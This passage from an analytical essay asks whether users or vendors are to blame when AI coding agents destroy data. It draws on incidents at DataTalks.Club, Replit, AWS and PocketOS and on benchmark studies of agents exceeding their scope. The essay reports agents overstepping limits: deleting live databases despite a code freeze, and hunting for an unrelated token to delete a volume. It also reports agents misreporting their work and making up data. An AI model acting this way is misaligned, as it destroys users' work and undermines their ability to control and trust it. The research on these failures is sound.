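A user can't retrain the model, but she can learn to write clearer prompts and keep backups. That is a good reason to give her advice, though it doesn't settle who was at fault, because the vendor can change the product.

### Users who blame themselves

Nielsen admits to telling himself "skill issue" when he can't get the results that other people claim. The software engineer Fred Hebert has seen developers apologise for their prompts when an agent gets something wrong. Developers who apologise this way are treating the bad result as proof of a bad prompt before anyone has checked whether a different prompt would have worked.

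The best-documented case of self-blame is Alexey Grigorev's. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers data and machine-learning engineering courses. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another of his websites to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. Terraform's "plan" command lists the changes it would make, "apply" makes them, and "destroy" removes everything listed in the state file.

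In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev explained that he put the new site into the Terraform project that already ran his course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and started building it all again.

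Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked it to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it. He did not notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then wrote that it would run "destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. But the state file now listed the live course platform, so the command deleted its database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

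"This incident was my fault," he wrote, explaining that he had relied too much on the agent to run Terraform, had never fully tested his backups and had not protected the database enough. He did not list poor wording among the causes. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had told the agent not to touch production, to delete only the new resources and to show him the list first. He also said he had been running it in a mode that skips approval requests.

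Other people picked out different causes:

- Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* put the deletion down to "improper supervision".
- Fortune gave the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop.
- On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a user called dsr12 (2026) shared the post, and one commenter replied that the whole point of having two steps is to check the plan before applying it.

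All of these are causes in the weak sense that Porter and colleagues describe. One could add AWS's practice of deleting automatic backups along with the database, which Grigorev says he had not known about.

The case against Grigorev is stronger than in most incidents. He ignored a warning, turned off the approval requests and saw that a "destroy" command was coming, and he teaches Terraform. His admission also deserves some weight because it embarrasses him. But he judged himself after he knew the outcome, and hindsight bias affects self-judgment too. At the time, he thought the command would remove only duplicates. He also has a reason to prefer an explanation he can act on, since he says he doesn't want to give up a tool that saves him so much time.

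He turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage, made backups that don't depend on Terraform, and began running the Terraform commands himself. These changes had little to do with prompting.

### What experiments and interviews show about blame

These cases don't show how people in general assign blame, because forum commenters choose to take part. Three studies come closer, although none used a real agent incident.

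For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people about AI and showed them seven invented chatbot conversations in which the AI behaved badly, for example by recommending a hotel inside a volcano. Participants faulted the human in every scenario, usually for not understanding the chatbot's limits or for failing to walk away. Banks reports that "more savvy users" frequently blamed poor prompting. One participant said the person had not given clear parameters.

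That fits the "skill issue" retort but is weak evidence for it. Banks doesn't say how many savvy users said this or compare them systematically with the others. She was the only analyst, and the chatbots in her scenarios gave bad answers rather than deleting anyone's files.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with people in the UK and the US. Participants read a story in which a user instructs an AI system and the system hacks bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several measures, including blame. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the user asked only for money and the AI itself chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. They also thought the user was much less able than the AI to foresee the outcome.

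Later experiments changed who decided what, or described the AI in more detail.

| What participants read | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for money and specifies hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking, and the story splits the AI into a language model and a tool that acts | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool |

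The second row is the closest to an underspecified instruction, and people blamed the AI more than the user in that case. In the last row, the user did the same thing in both stories, but her score fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the AI as two components. Her ratings also fell when Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests. So how much blame a user gets may depend on how many other parties the account mentions. A forum post about "me and Claude", for example, leaves out the harness, the default settings and the database host.

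This has limited implications for deletions, for two reasons. Hacking a bank is a crime against other people, while the user whose files disappear is usually the victim. A high score for the AI also doesn't identify a person or company that should answer for the harm, and Porter and colleagues argue that someone still has to.

An older experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), measured blame through changes in pay. The 149 participants, at a German university, solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on the chooser's own answers or on a delegate's. For some the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could then raise or cut, by up to €4, the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, setting an amount for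 each possible outcome.

When the answer was wrong, they gave people who had delegated to the algorithm an average of about €1.30, compared with €0.85 for people who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). With human delegates the figures were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto a machine more easily than onto another person, which is roughly the opposite of what the moral crumple zone idea implies.

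The effect is small, and they tested each difference separately instead of testing whether one was larger than the other. Their delegators could be criticized only for deciding to delegate, because they had no chance to word an instruction badly, choose a reckless setting or look away at the wrong moment. Users of AI agents can do all of these things. Their critics are often users of the same tools. These critics may find it comforting to think that the victim made a mistake they wouldn't make, but this is a guess that none of the three studies tests.

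These studies also don't measure how often people make the accusation after real agent incidents. The examples show that vendors, commenters and users all make it, but not whether it is the usual response or just a memorable one.

### Who writes the account

The people who investigated the Strasbourg and Cali crashes worked for public bodies that had neither built nor flown the aircraft, and they had recordings from the flights. By contrast, public accounts of agent incidents mostly come from the vendor or the victim. OpenAI explained the GPT-5.6 deletions, Grigorev explained his own incident, and the story of the 48,000 files comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

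Grigorev's two accounts quote the agent differently, which may be an honest lapse of memory. In his blog post, the agent writes that "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler". In the Rootly interview, he says it called deleting the resources one by one "boring". The difference matters little here, but in another case the exact wording of a proposal could determine whether the user had fair warning.

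Victims often publish the agent's "confession". After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given: I guessed instead of verifying", as ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported. Such a statement deserves much less weight than a person's confession as evidence that the user was not at fault.

A model produces a confession as it does any other output, by continuing the text it has received. By then, that text includes the record of what it did and usually a question from an upset user. Some of the confession may be accurate. If the record contains no command that checked what would be deleted, the agent did not verify this, but anyone can see that from the record. A statement about why the model chose the command is much harder to check. It may only be a plausible explanation composed afterwards, and a question like "Why did you break my rules?" already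 suggests the answer. The complaints Mittal and colleagues collected show that agents also sometimes misreport their work.

The same caution applies when a confession favours the vendor. If the agent had written that the user's instructions were ambiguous, that wouldn't have shown that they were. The prompt, the standing instructions, the permission settings and the command log are better evidence, particularly if someone with no stake in the answer can examine all of them.

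That kind of outside scrutiny does sometimes happen. In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood published reports on an incident from the previous month, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. But this was a vendor's own test, so nobody could blame a customer's prompt.

### The accusation as an argument

Most of the complaints in these cases point to something the user could have done differently. That is almost always possible to find, so a fair critic needs to show more. The complaint that nobody was watching can be put in the same terms as the other two, because a user who steps in is giving the agent one more instruction, to stop. At its strongest, the accusation then has four premises:

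1. The instruction or setting was deficient. It fell short of what a competent user would have supplied at the time, and not only of what someone could write after seeing the damage.
2. A better one would have prevented the harm. The same agent, with the same files and credentials, would have acted on it correctly.
3. The user could have known this, from what she could see beforehand and what anyone could reasonably expect her to learn.
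4. Supplying it was the user's job, and not a job for her employer, the agent vendor, the model developer or the infrastructure provider.

If all four are true, the user is at fault, though others may be too. If any of them is false, the critic hasn't shown that she deserves the blame, even if she might still have something to learn from the incident.

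## Whether better wording would have prevented the harm

Critics usually argue that a prompt was deficient by offering a sentence that they say would have saved the data. They therefore tend to argue for the first two premises together, that the user left something out and that including it would have prevented the harm. In some incidents, though, the user had already included it.

### A code freeze and a page renumbering

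In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts programming projects online. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did.

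Besides the code freeze, he had also banned all changes without permission, which covers a database even if a code freeze, read literally, covers only code. He could have added little beyond repetition, and that had not worked before. By his own account, he had told the same agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make up data, and it had continued to do so.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which users could discuss plans with the agent without putting the code at risk, which is roughly a code freeze enforced by software. He didn't suggest a better prompt. Masad was facing bad publicity and had reasons to be gracious to a customer, so his response wasn't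 a neutral finding of fault. Still, Replit was in the best position to know what had gone wrong, and separating the databases would protect users whatever they typed.

The case for better wording is stronger for a law professor who asked an agent to renumber pages and lost lecture notes. Few people associate renumbering with deletion, so a competent user could easily leave out a warning. The right warning depends on how the agent lost the notes. "Do not delete anything" might not have been enough, because an agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it. Suppose each page is a separate file and the agent renames page 12 as page 13 while the old page 13 is still there. Many commands will replace the old page without any warning, and an agent could run one while following the user's instruction literally.

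"Copy the folder and work only on the copy" is a better instruction because the professor wouldn't have had to predict how the loss would happen. If the agent had followed it, the notes would very probably have survived. But the developer who lost 48,218 files had given his agent much the same instruction.

In one case it's hard to think of wording that would have helped, and in the other it's easy, at least for somebody who already knows what went missing. Neither case shows how often better wording works, because that would require running the same request again with different words, which researchers can do in an experiment but nobody can do after the fact.

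### What clearer instructions changed

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench from 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. For each job they wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 others by swapping phrases, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The prompts vary in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how exactly they identify the object (four levels, from a full and unique name to phrases like "the old one"), and whether the job is on a contained system or on a shared or live one. Within each job, the files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so only the wording can explain a difference in results between prompts.

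They tested five combinations of harness and model: Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex with Codex-5.1-mini, and OpenCode with each of those models and with DeepSeek-v4. They turned off approval requests. After each run, a script compared the system's state with its state before the run. It recorded a boundary violation if the agent had acted on the wrong object or done something broader or more destructive than the job required, even if the agent had also finished the job.

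The agents violated a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the agents often stopped without acting, and the range across all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. Neither range estimates how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because 31 of the 32 prompts for each job were vaguer or riskier than the explicit one.

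The comparison between prompts is more useful. Among runs in which the agent acted:

| What the prompt did | Wrong object | Action too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Named the object exactly | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Identified the object in the vaguest way | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Stated the action most clearly | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Stated the action least clearly | 50.4% | 66.3% |

Naming the object made by far the largest difference. Ji and colleagues call it "the cheapest lever a user controls", which seems right, provided the user knows the name. Placing the job on a live system made almost no difference, though a user might expect an agent to be more careful there. The agents acted in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the others, with nearly identical rates of violation.

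Even when the prompt named the exact object, the agents exceeded the scope in almost a third of the runs in which they acted. That average includes prompts that were vague about the action, so a fully explicit prompt would presumably do better. Across the same range of wordings, agents exceeded the scope in 14.4% of runs for office work such as closing issues and 59.8% for deployment and traffic work, where a change to a shared mechanism can affect much more than the object in the prompt. Wording that is clear enough for one system may therefore be too vague for another. Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are small, cheap models, and larger ones may infer the intended scope more accurately.

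Ji and colleagues varied how well the prompt described the job, while Qu and colleagues tested the other common advice, to tell the agent its limits. For each of 76 scenarios in their benchmark, OverEager-Gen, they wrote two prompts that were identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both in Claude Code with three models and counted the runs in which the agent took an out-of-scope action.

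| Model | With stated limits | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

All three differences are too large to put down to chance. Qu and colleagues regard the effect as a problem for benchmark designers, because an agent with a list of limits can check its actions against the list instead of inferring what the user would want. A user, though, would write the list so that the agent didn't have to infer this.

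The effect mostly disappeared in their larger test, which used 500 scenarios and varied five features at once, including the style of the prompt, the number of files and how explicit the limits were. With GLM-4.6, agents overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios without stated limits and 11.8% with explicit ones. With MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were 13.2% and 10.1%. Differences that small could easily be chance, but with about 170 scenarios in each group, the test was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios in the smaller test by hand and treat its result as an upper bound. When they repeated that test with a different random seed, MiniMax's rate without stated limits was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

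The choice of harness mattered more than the stated limits. In the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, another coding harness, again with confirmations turned off in both. OpenHands agents also completed slightly more of the tasks, so doing less work doesn't explain their lower rate. The rates are probably somewhat too high, because human reviewers confirmed only 19 of 25 sampled violations that the automatic scoring had flagged, but that can't account for a gap this large. A user who lost files in Claude Code might well have kept them by using the same prompt in a different product.

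OpenHands also had failures, including one where the prompt stated what was out of scope. Qu and colleagues describe a run with GLM-4.6 on a folder containing some rubbish, a directory called "legacy" and a README marked "do not delete". The agent deleted the rubbish and then the whole legacy directory, including the README and a database file that the company needed for compliance. As with Lemkin, it's hard to see what another sentence in the prompt would have added.

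Huang and colleagues found the largest effect from stating limits. Their benchmark, AM-Bench, has 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each of 20 pairings of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as compliant only if the agent kept to every limit in the complete version, including any missing from the version it received.

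| Constraints | Runs that kept to the limits | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 98.7% | 77.0% |
| Ambiguous | 46.6% | 72.3% |
| Missing | 4.7% | 77.5% |

The best evidence for people who blame the wording is that agents almost always respected the limits when they were clear and almost always broke them when nobody mentioned them. The completion figures hardly changed, so a user who looked only at the finished work would not have noticed the difference.

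Two features of the design make the effect look larger than it would be for ordinary users. First, Huang and colleagues planted tools in each task that gave access to protected material, so an agent with no warning had plenty of opportunity to go wrong. In all three runs of one task without the limits, the agents created a storage bucket correctly but also read an account profile and a packet of root credentials. Second, the researchers changed more than the user's request. In a task about access logs, the complete version of the tool descriptions labels two documents as private or secret, while the ambiguous version presents them as material for validation. Users don't normally write tool descriptions, so some of the 94-point difference in compliance reflects clear labelling by the people who supply the tools, and the experiment doesn't separate that from clear prompting.

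### "Would have prevented" as a statement about odds

The same prompt can lead to different commands, even in identical folders, because a model normally chooses each piece of its output by a weighted random draw. AM-Bench found this variation even when the instructions were complete. With one of the DeepSeek models, at least one of three identical runs succeeded in 92.2% of the pairings of task and harness, but all three succeeded in only 69.3%. The same prompt therefore had mixed results in more than a fifth of the pairings.

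Suppose one wording of a clean-up request causes harm in 2% of runs and a better wording causes harm in 0.5%. If 10,000 people use each wording once, the first causes 200 harms and the second causes 50, so the better wording reduces the number of harms by three quarters.

Suppose for now that the better wording never causes a harm that the worse one would have avoided. Then 50 of the 200 people would have lost their files anyway, and nobody can tell which 50, because they never ran the agent with the better wording. A critic who tells one of the 200 that the better wording would have prevented her loss therefore has a 75% chance of being right, and can accurately say only that it would probably have prevented it.

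The assumption may not hold, because a longer prompt can introduce a misreading of its own. In principle, the better wording could save all 200 of these people while harming 50 others. Harm would still fall by three quarters overall, but the critic would be right about all of the original 200. We can't tell from the two rates alone whether this possibility or the assumption is closer to the truth.

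A 75% chance is still a good basis for advice, and it would satisfy a court that asks only whether something is more likely than not. But the argument depends heavily on the size of the effect. If the better wording had reduced the rate from 2% to 1.5%, a reduction of only a quarter, then on the same assumption the critic would be wrong about three victims out of four.

The example also shows why other people's experience is a poor guide. Of the 10,000 people who used the worse wording, 9,800 lost nothing and may conclude that their prompts are fine. Of the 250 people who lost something, 50 had used the better wording, so an onlooker who assumes that every victim wrote a bad prompt would be wrong about one in five of them.

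The same calculation can be applied to the experiments. The UnderSpecBench violation rates below are multiplied by the share of runs where the agents acted, so that all the figures are based on full sets of runs.

| Comparison | Less clear | Clearer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues: object named exactly, wrong-object actions | 45% | 7% | 85% |
| Ji and colleagues: object named exactly, actions too broad | 52% | 22% | 57% |
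| Qu and colleagues: limits stated, 76 chosen scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 3.9% | 75% |
| Qu and colleagues: limits stated, 500 mixed scenarios, GLM-4.6 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 18% |
| Huang and colleagues: constraints stated in full instead of missing | 95.3% | 1.3% | 99% |

The clearer version did better in every row, so wording does matter. But the reductions run from 18% to 99%, and the 18% may not be a real effect. A critic who wants to use the second premise has to say what was wrong with the prompt. The critic has a strong case if the user wrote "the old database" when there were three old databases, or left out a limit that the agent could not have guessed. If the complaint is only that she should have added a general reminder to stay within scope, the evidence that this would have prevented the harm is weak. The tests also measured violations, many of which do no damage. Researchers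 designed the tests to be tricky, so the reductions may not carry over to everyday work.

### Whether the agent could have asked

Comparing two prompts leaves out the possibility that the agent could have asked for the missing information. If it could have asked and would have received the answer, a better prompt was only one way to prevent the harm. Whether the agent has a duty to ask is a separate question.

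Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks that models could do with complete instructions, and gave the agents a tool to question a simulated user who knew the missing details. On 100 tasks involving outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every complete version in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47 with details missing and 78 when it could also ask about them, so asking recovered more than half of the lost tasks.

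An agent asked questions more or less often depending on what it had been told about the user's time. Pu and colleagues added a note about this to the standing instructions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran 300 trials with each version of the instructions.

| What the note told the agent | Questions asked | Gain in partial-progress score |
|---|---|---|
| The user is sitting with you, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
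| The user is doing other things but is available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| (no note) | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is very busy and should not be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked a third fewer questions when told that the user was very busy than when given no note, and fewer than half as many as when told that the user was waiting to answer. A vendor may put such a note in its product's standing instructions, so the same underspecified instruction could lead to a question in one product and a deletion in another. The experiment measured unfinished tasks rather than damage, so it doesn't show how many deletions a question would have prevented.

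Pu and colleagues also found that describing a detail vaguely can be worse than leaving it out. When they replaced a detail with words like "the file", agents often made a confident and incorrect assumption, but when they removed it entirely, agents sometimes noticed that something was missing. "The old files" is a vague phrase of this kind, because it gives the agent just enough information to act on.

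In UnderSpecBench, agents asked questions more often as the object became harder to identify. They did not consistently ask more as the action became vaguer, and they asked at most slightly more often when the job was on a live system. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object gives the agent something definite to ask about, such as which of four branches the user means. A vague action offers no such list, and a dangerous setting isn't a missing fact at all. How often agents asked also depended on the model and harness. Inside OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, possibly because Codex makes it easier for the model to ask the user questions.

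Relying on agents to ask about unclear instructions works worst for limits on what they may do. In AM-Bench, agents asked for information or permission in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 5.8% when the constraints were ambiguous and 4.9% when they were missing. That makes sense, since an agent can tell when it has no goal but has no reason to suspect a restriction that nobody mentioned.

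Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking without answering the agents' questions. They replaced each run in which an agent had asked with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. They estimated that asking would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, mostly because agents would finish more tasks, and by about 3 points when the constraints were unclear. The second figure is low mainly because the agents rarely asked. When constraints were missing, they asked in only 4.9% of runs, but this would raise compliance by 4.7 points, so asking would have fixed the problem in nearly all of those runs. However, the method assumes that any question gives the agent every missing detail, whereas an agent that asks which file format the user wants won't learn that the credentials are off limits.

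Newer and stronger models still seem to ask users little about what they left out. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. A language model played users of different ages, backgrounds and levels of expertise, phrased each task as the user would, and answered up to five questions per run. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs. Only 24% of those questions were about something the user had left out.

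Agents met an average of 68.9% of each task's requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the users' own versions. Expert users did best, at 50.4%, and older users worst, at 40.2%, which is some support for the idea that people who write better requests get better results. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 cases in which a user's version scored below the original. In 17.1% of them, the agent lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned, so the natural remedy is a fuller request. In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user had asked for and still got at least one requirement wrong. Another 11.2% weren't really failures, since the user had asked to see a draft or review the work first, and the agent had stopped as instructed.

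This breakdown is less certain than the percentages suggest. A language model did the classification, and the two people who checked parts of it agreed with it only weakly to moderately, after correcting for chance agreement, about whether a user had raised a given requirement. The users were also simulated, and an unsatisfactory dinner suggestion is much less serious than a deleted database. But if the figures are even roughly right, most of the shortfall came from poor execution of instructions that the users had given.

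When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' versions fell from 0.434 to 0.421. With the original instructions, its score on tasks that required it to do something on a website fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user answered with new constraints that weren't in the original task. Requiring an agent to ask a question doesn't ensure that it asks about the right thing.

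### Ordinary language and cockpit controls

Some of the confidence behind "you should have prompted better" may come from machines that always respond to the same input in the same way. At Cali, if the pilot had entered the full name of the Rozo beacon, the flight computer would have selected Rozo every time, because its database matched each entry to one beacon. At Strasbourg, on the leading hypothesis, the same number entered in the other mode would have produced the intended descent. In both cases an investigator can say with near certainty what the aircraft would have done with the correct input, and could check by entering that input in a simulator.

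Someone who proposes better wording after an incident is usually proposing something that nobody has tested. Nobody can look up what an agent will do with a given prompt, because a user can phrase a request in any number of ways, and the effect of each depends on the model, the harness, the contents of the folder and chance. A vendor can also change the model overnight. The person proposing the new wording could test it by restoring the folder and running both versions, but a handful of runs would be too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm in 2% of runs and harm in 0.5%, they would need to run each wording roughly 900 times. A vendor could do this, but a commenter on a forum is more likely to try the new wording once and, if it works, treat that as proof.

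Defenders of user responsibility can reply that language gives users more ways to protect themselves than a control panel does. A user can type "show me what you are about to do, and wait", an instruction that a pilot can't give with any knob in an A320. She can also describe dangers that the designers never thought of. This flexibility is a large part of why people want agents that take instructions in plain words. It also makes it reasonable to expect more from a prompt when the user knows that a mistake would be serious.

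Typing "wait for my approval" makes an agent more likely to wait but doesn't guarantee it. Lemkin had typed a similar instruction. After losing his course platform, Grigorev switched on deletion protection, which makes the database host refuse a delete command regardless of how the user worded the request or how the model interpreted it.

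## Whether permission settings are the user's choice

An agent can't delete a database with a credential that doesn't allow deletion, however it reads the prompt. Critics who blame the user's permission settings therefore have a stronger case than critics who blame her wording when they claim that a better choice would have prevented the harm. But it's harder for them to show that she made a choice at all. In two prominent cases, it's hard to find anyone who knowingly gave the agent the power to delete anything, even though people talk about permissions as something the user "gave" it.

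### Amazon's misconfigured role

In mid-December 2025, some customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their AWS spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and had followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval for the changes, though they normally would have.

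Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a public statement, Amazon attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a bundle of permissions that a person or program can take on. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

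Amazon disputes both the cause and the scale of the event. It says that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer contacted it about the interruption, and that the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false". That denial seems to conflict with its earlier comments to the Financial Times, which blamed user error "in both instances" and said the other incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Perhaps Amazon accepts that a second incident happened but doesn't count it as an AWS outage. It acknowledges that AI tools played a part but calls this a coincidence. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

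Amazon's argument has considerable merit. A role that lets an agent delete a live environment also lets a tired engineer or a badly written script delete it, and a narrower role would have stopped all of them. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, similarly told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, whether or not AI is involved.

Even if any tool could have done it, some tools may have been more likely to than others. A role with too much access may cause no harm for years if the people who hold it would never delete a running service to fix a fault. It becomes more dangerous if they lend it to an agent that might do so. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, so outsiders can't check.

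Amazon also hasn't said who configured the role. "User error" suggests the engineer was at fault, but Amazon described the permissions as "broader than expected", so it doesn't sound as if anyone decided that this engineer's agent should be able to delete the environment. Amazon was the employer, the agent vendor and the infrastructure provider, yet it attributed the error to the individual user, a pattern Elish describes as a moral crumple zone.

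Amazon also hasn't said whether the engineer had left Kiro's approval requests on, which is the default. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon as saying that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take", a setting separate from the AWS role. If the engineer had left the requests on, he presumably approved the deletion, and if he had turned them off, he chose to work without that check. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that he had turned them off.

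Afterwards Amazon introduced staff training and required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. If the role had been the whole problem, correcting it would have been enough. Peer review makes more sense if Amazon also thought that one engineer with an agent was too weak a check on a live system. But the new rule covers changes made with any tool or by hand, as one would expect if Amazon believed its own explanation. Remedies are also weak evidence about causes. US courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because doing so would discourage repairs. The remedy is better evidence about who had the power to act, since a single engineer can't require peer review across a company.

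The Financial Times also reported that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and that it tracked adoption closely. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes this as a target for Kiro, but the original report refers to AI tools in general. The target gives engineers slightly less choice about whether to use an agent. It doesn't explain the agent's access, though, because a developer could meet the target by having an agent write one test a week, with no access to a live service.

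Meta gave a comparable explanation in August 2026, when it said that a contractor had misconfigured a test.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane describes what the agent did next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

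The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token to do this, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove that it has permission. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which his services appear. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the deletion, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

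Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings they could no longer find. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Monday.

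A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* asked why anyone would give an agent permission to run the deletion command. Crane says he never knowingly did. But an agent's permissions include any credential it can find on the user's machine, whatever the credential was meant for.

Anthropic already knew that agents could behave this way before Crane lost his data. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. One typical honest mistake it lists is an agent taking a shared resource for a test one. Anthropic says it documented such overeager behaviour in the system card, its published report on safety testing, for Claude Opus 4.6, the model Crane was using.

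### Who decided what the token could do

Everyone agrees that the token had far more access than its purpose required. They disagree about how it came to have it.

Crane blames Railway for giving him no warning when he created the token. He writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access, and that he would never have stored this one if he had known. He also blames Cursor, whose advertised safeguards against destructive commands failed to stop this one.

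Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied on X that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". A few days later he told ABC News, in a statement quoted by Good Morning America, that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old endpoint. This route into Railway's system lacked the usual delay on deletions. He added that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and still had no answer 30 hours later. The two accounts can both be true because Cooper counts the 30 minutes from when they connected, not from Crane's first alert.

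Cooper's colleague Abdelwahab conceded more in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that a token with the right scope existed, but that the process didn't make it obvious which token to pick and "the path of least resistance" produced one with too much access.

Many commenters on Hacker News held Crane responsible. They complained that he blamed everyone but himself, and said he should have checked what the token could do, kept it away from the agent and stored a backup elsewhere. Others objected that Railway should not let an ordinary token delete a database and its backups in one request, or that Crane was entitled to believe Cursor's claims about its product.

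| Account | How the token came to have so much access | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crane | Railway gives every token full access and didn't warn him | Railway deleted the data without confirmation, and Cursor's safeguards failed |
| Cooper | The customer's agent had a token with full permissions | An old endpoint had no delay on deletions |
| Abdelwahab | A narrower token existed, but the easiest route led to a broad one | The agent used the one route where deletion was immediate |
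| Critics on Hacker News | Crane didn't check what he was creating | He trusted an agent and had no independent backup |

Crane was wrong that every token is effectively root, and Abdelwahab was right that a narrower kind existed. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists account tokens, which work on everything the user owns, workspace tokens, which work in one workspace, and project tokens, which work in one environment of one project. Crane's mistake is easy to understand, though. According to the documentation, a user creates an account token by choosing "No workspace" from a menu, and few people would guess that this gives access to every workspace.

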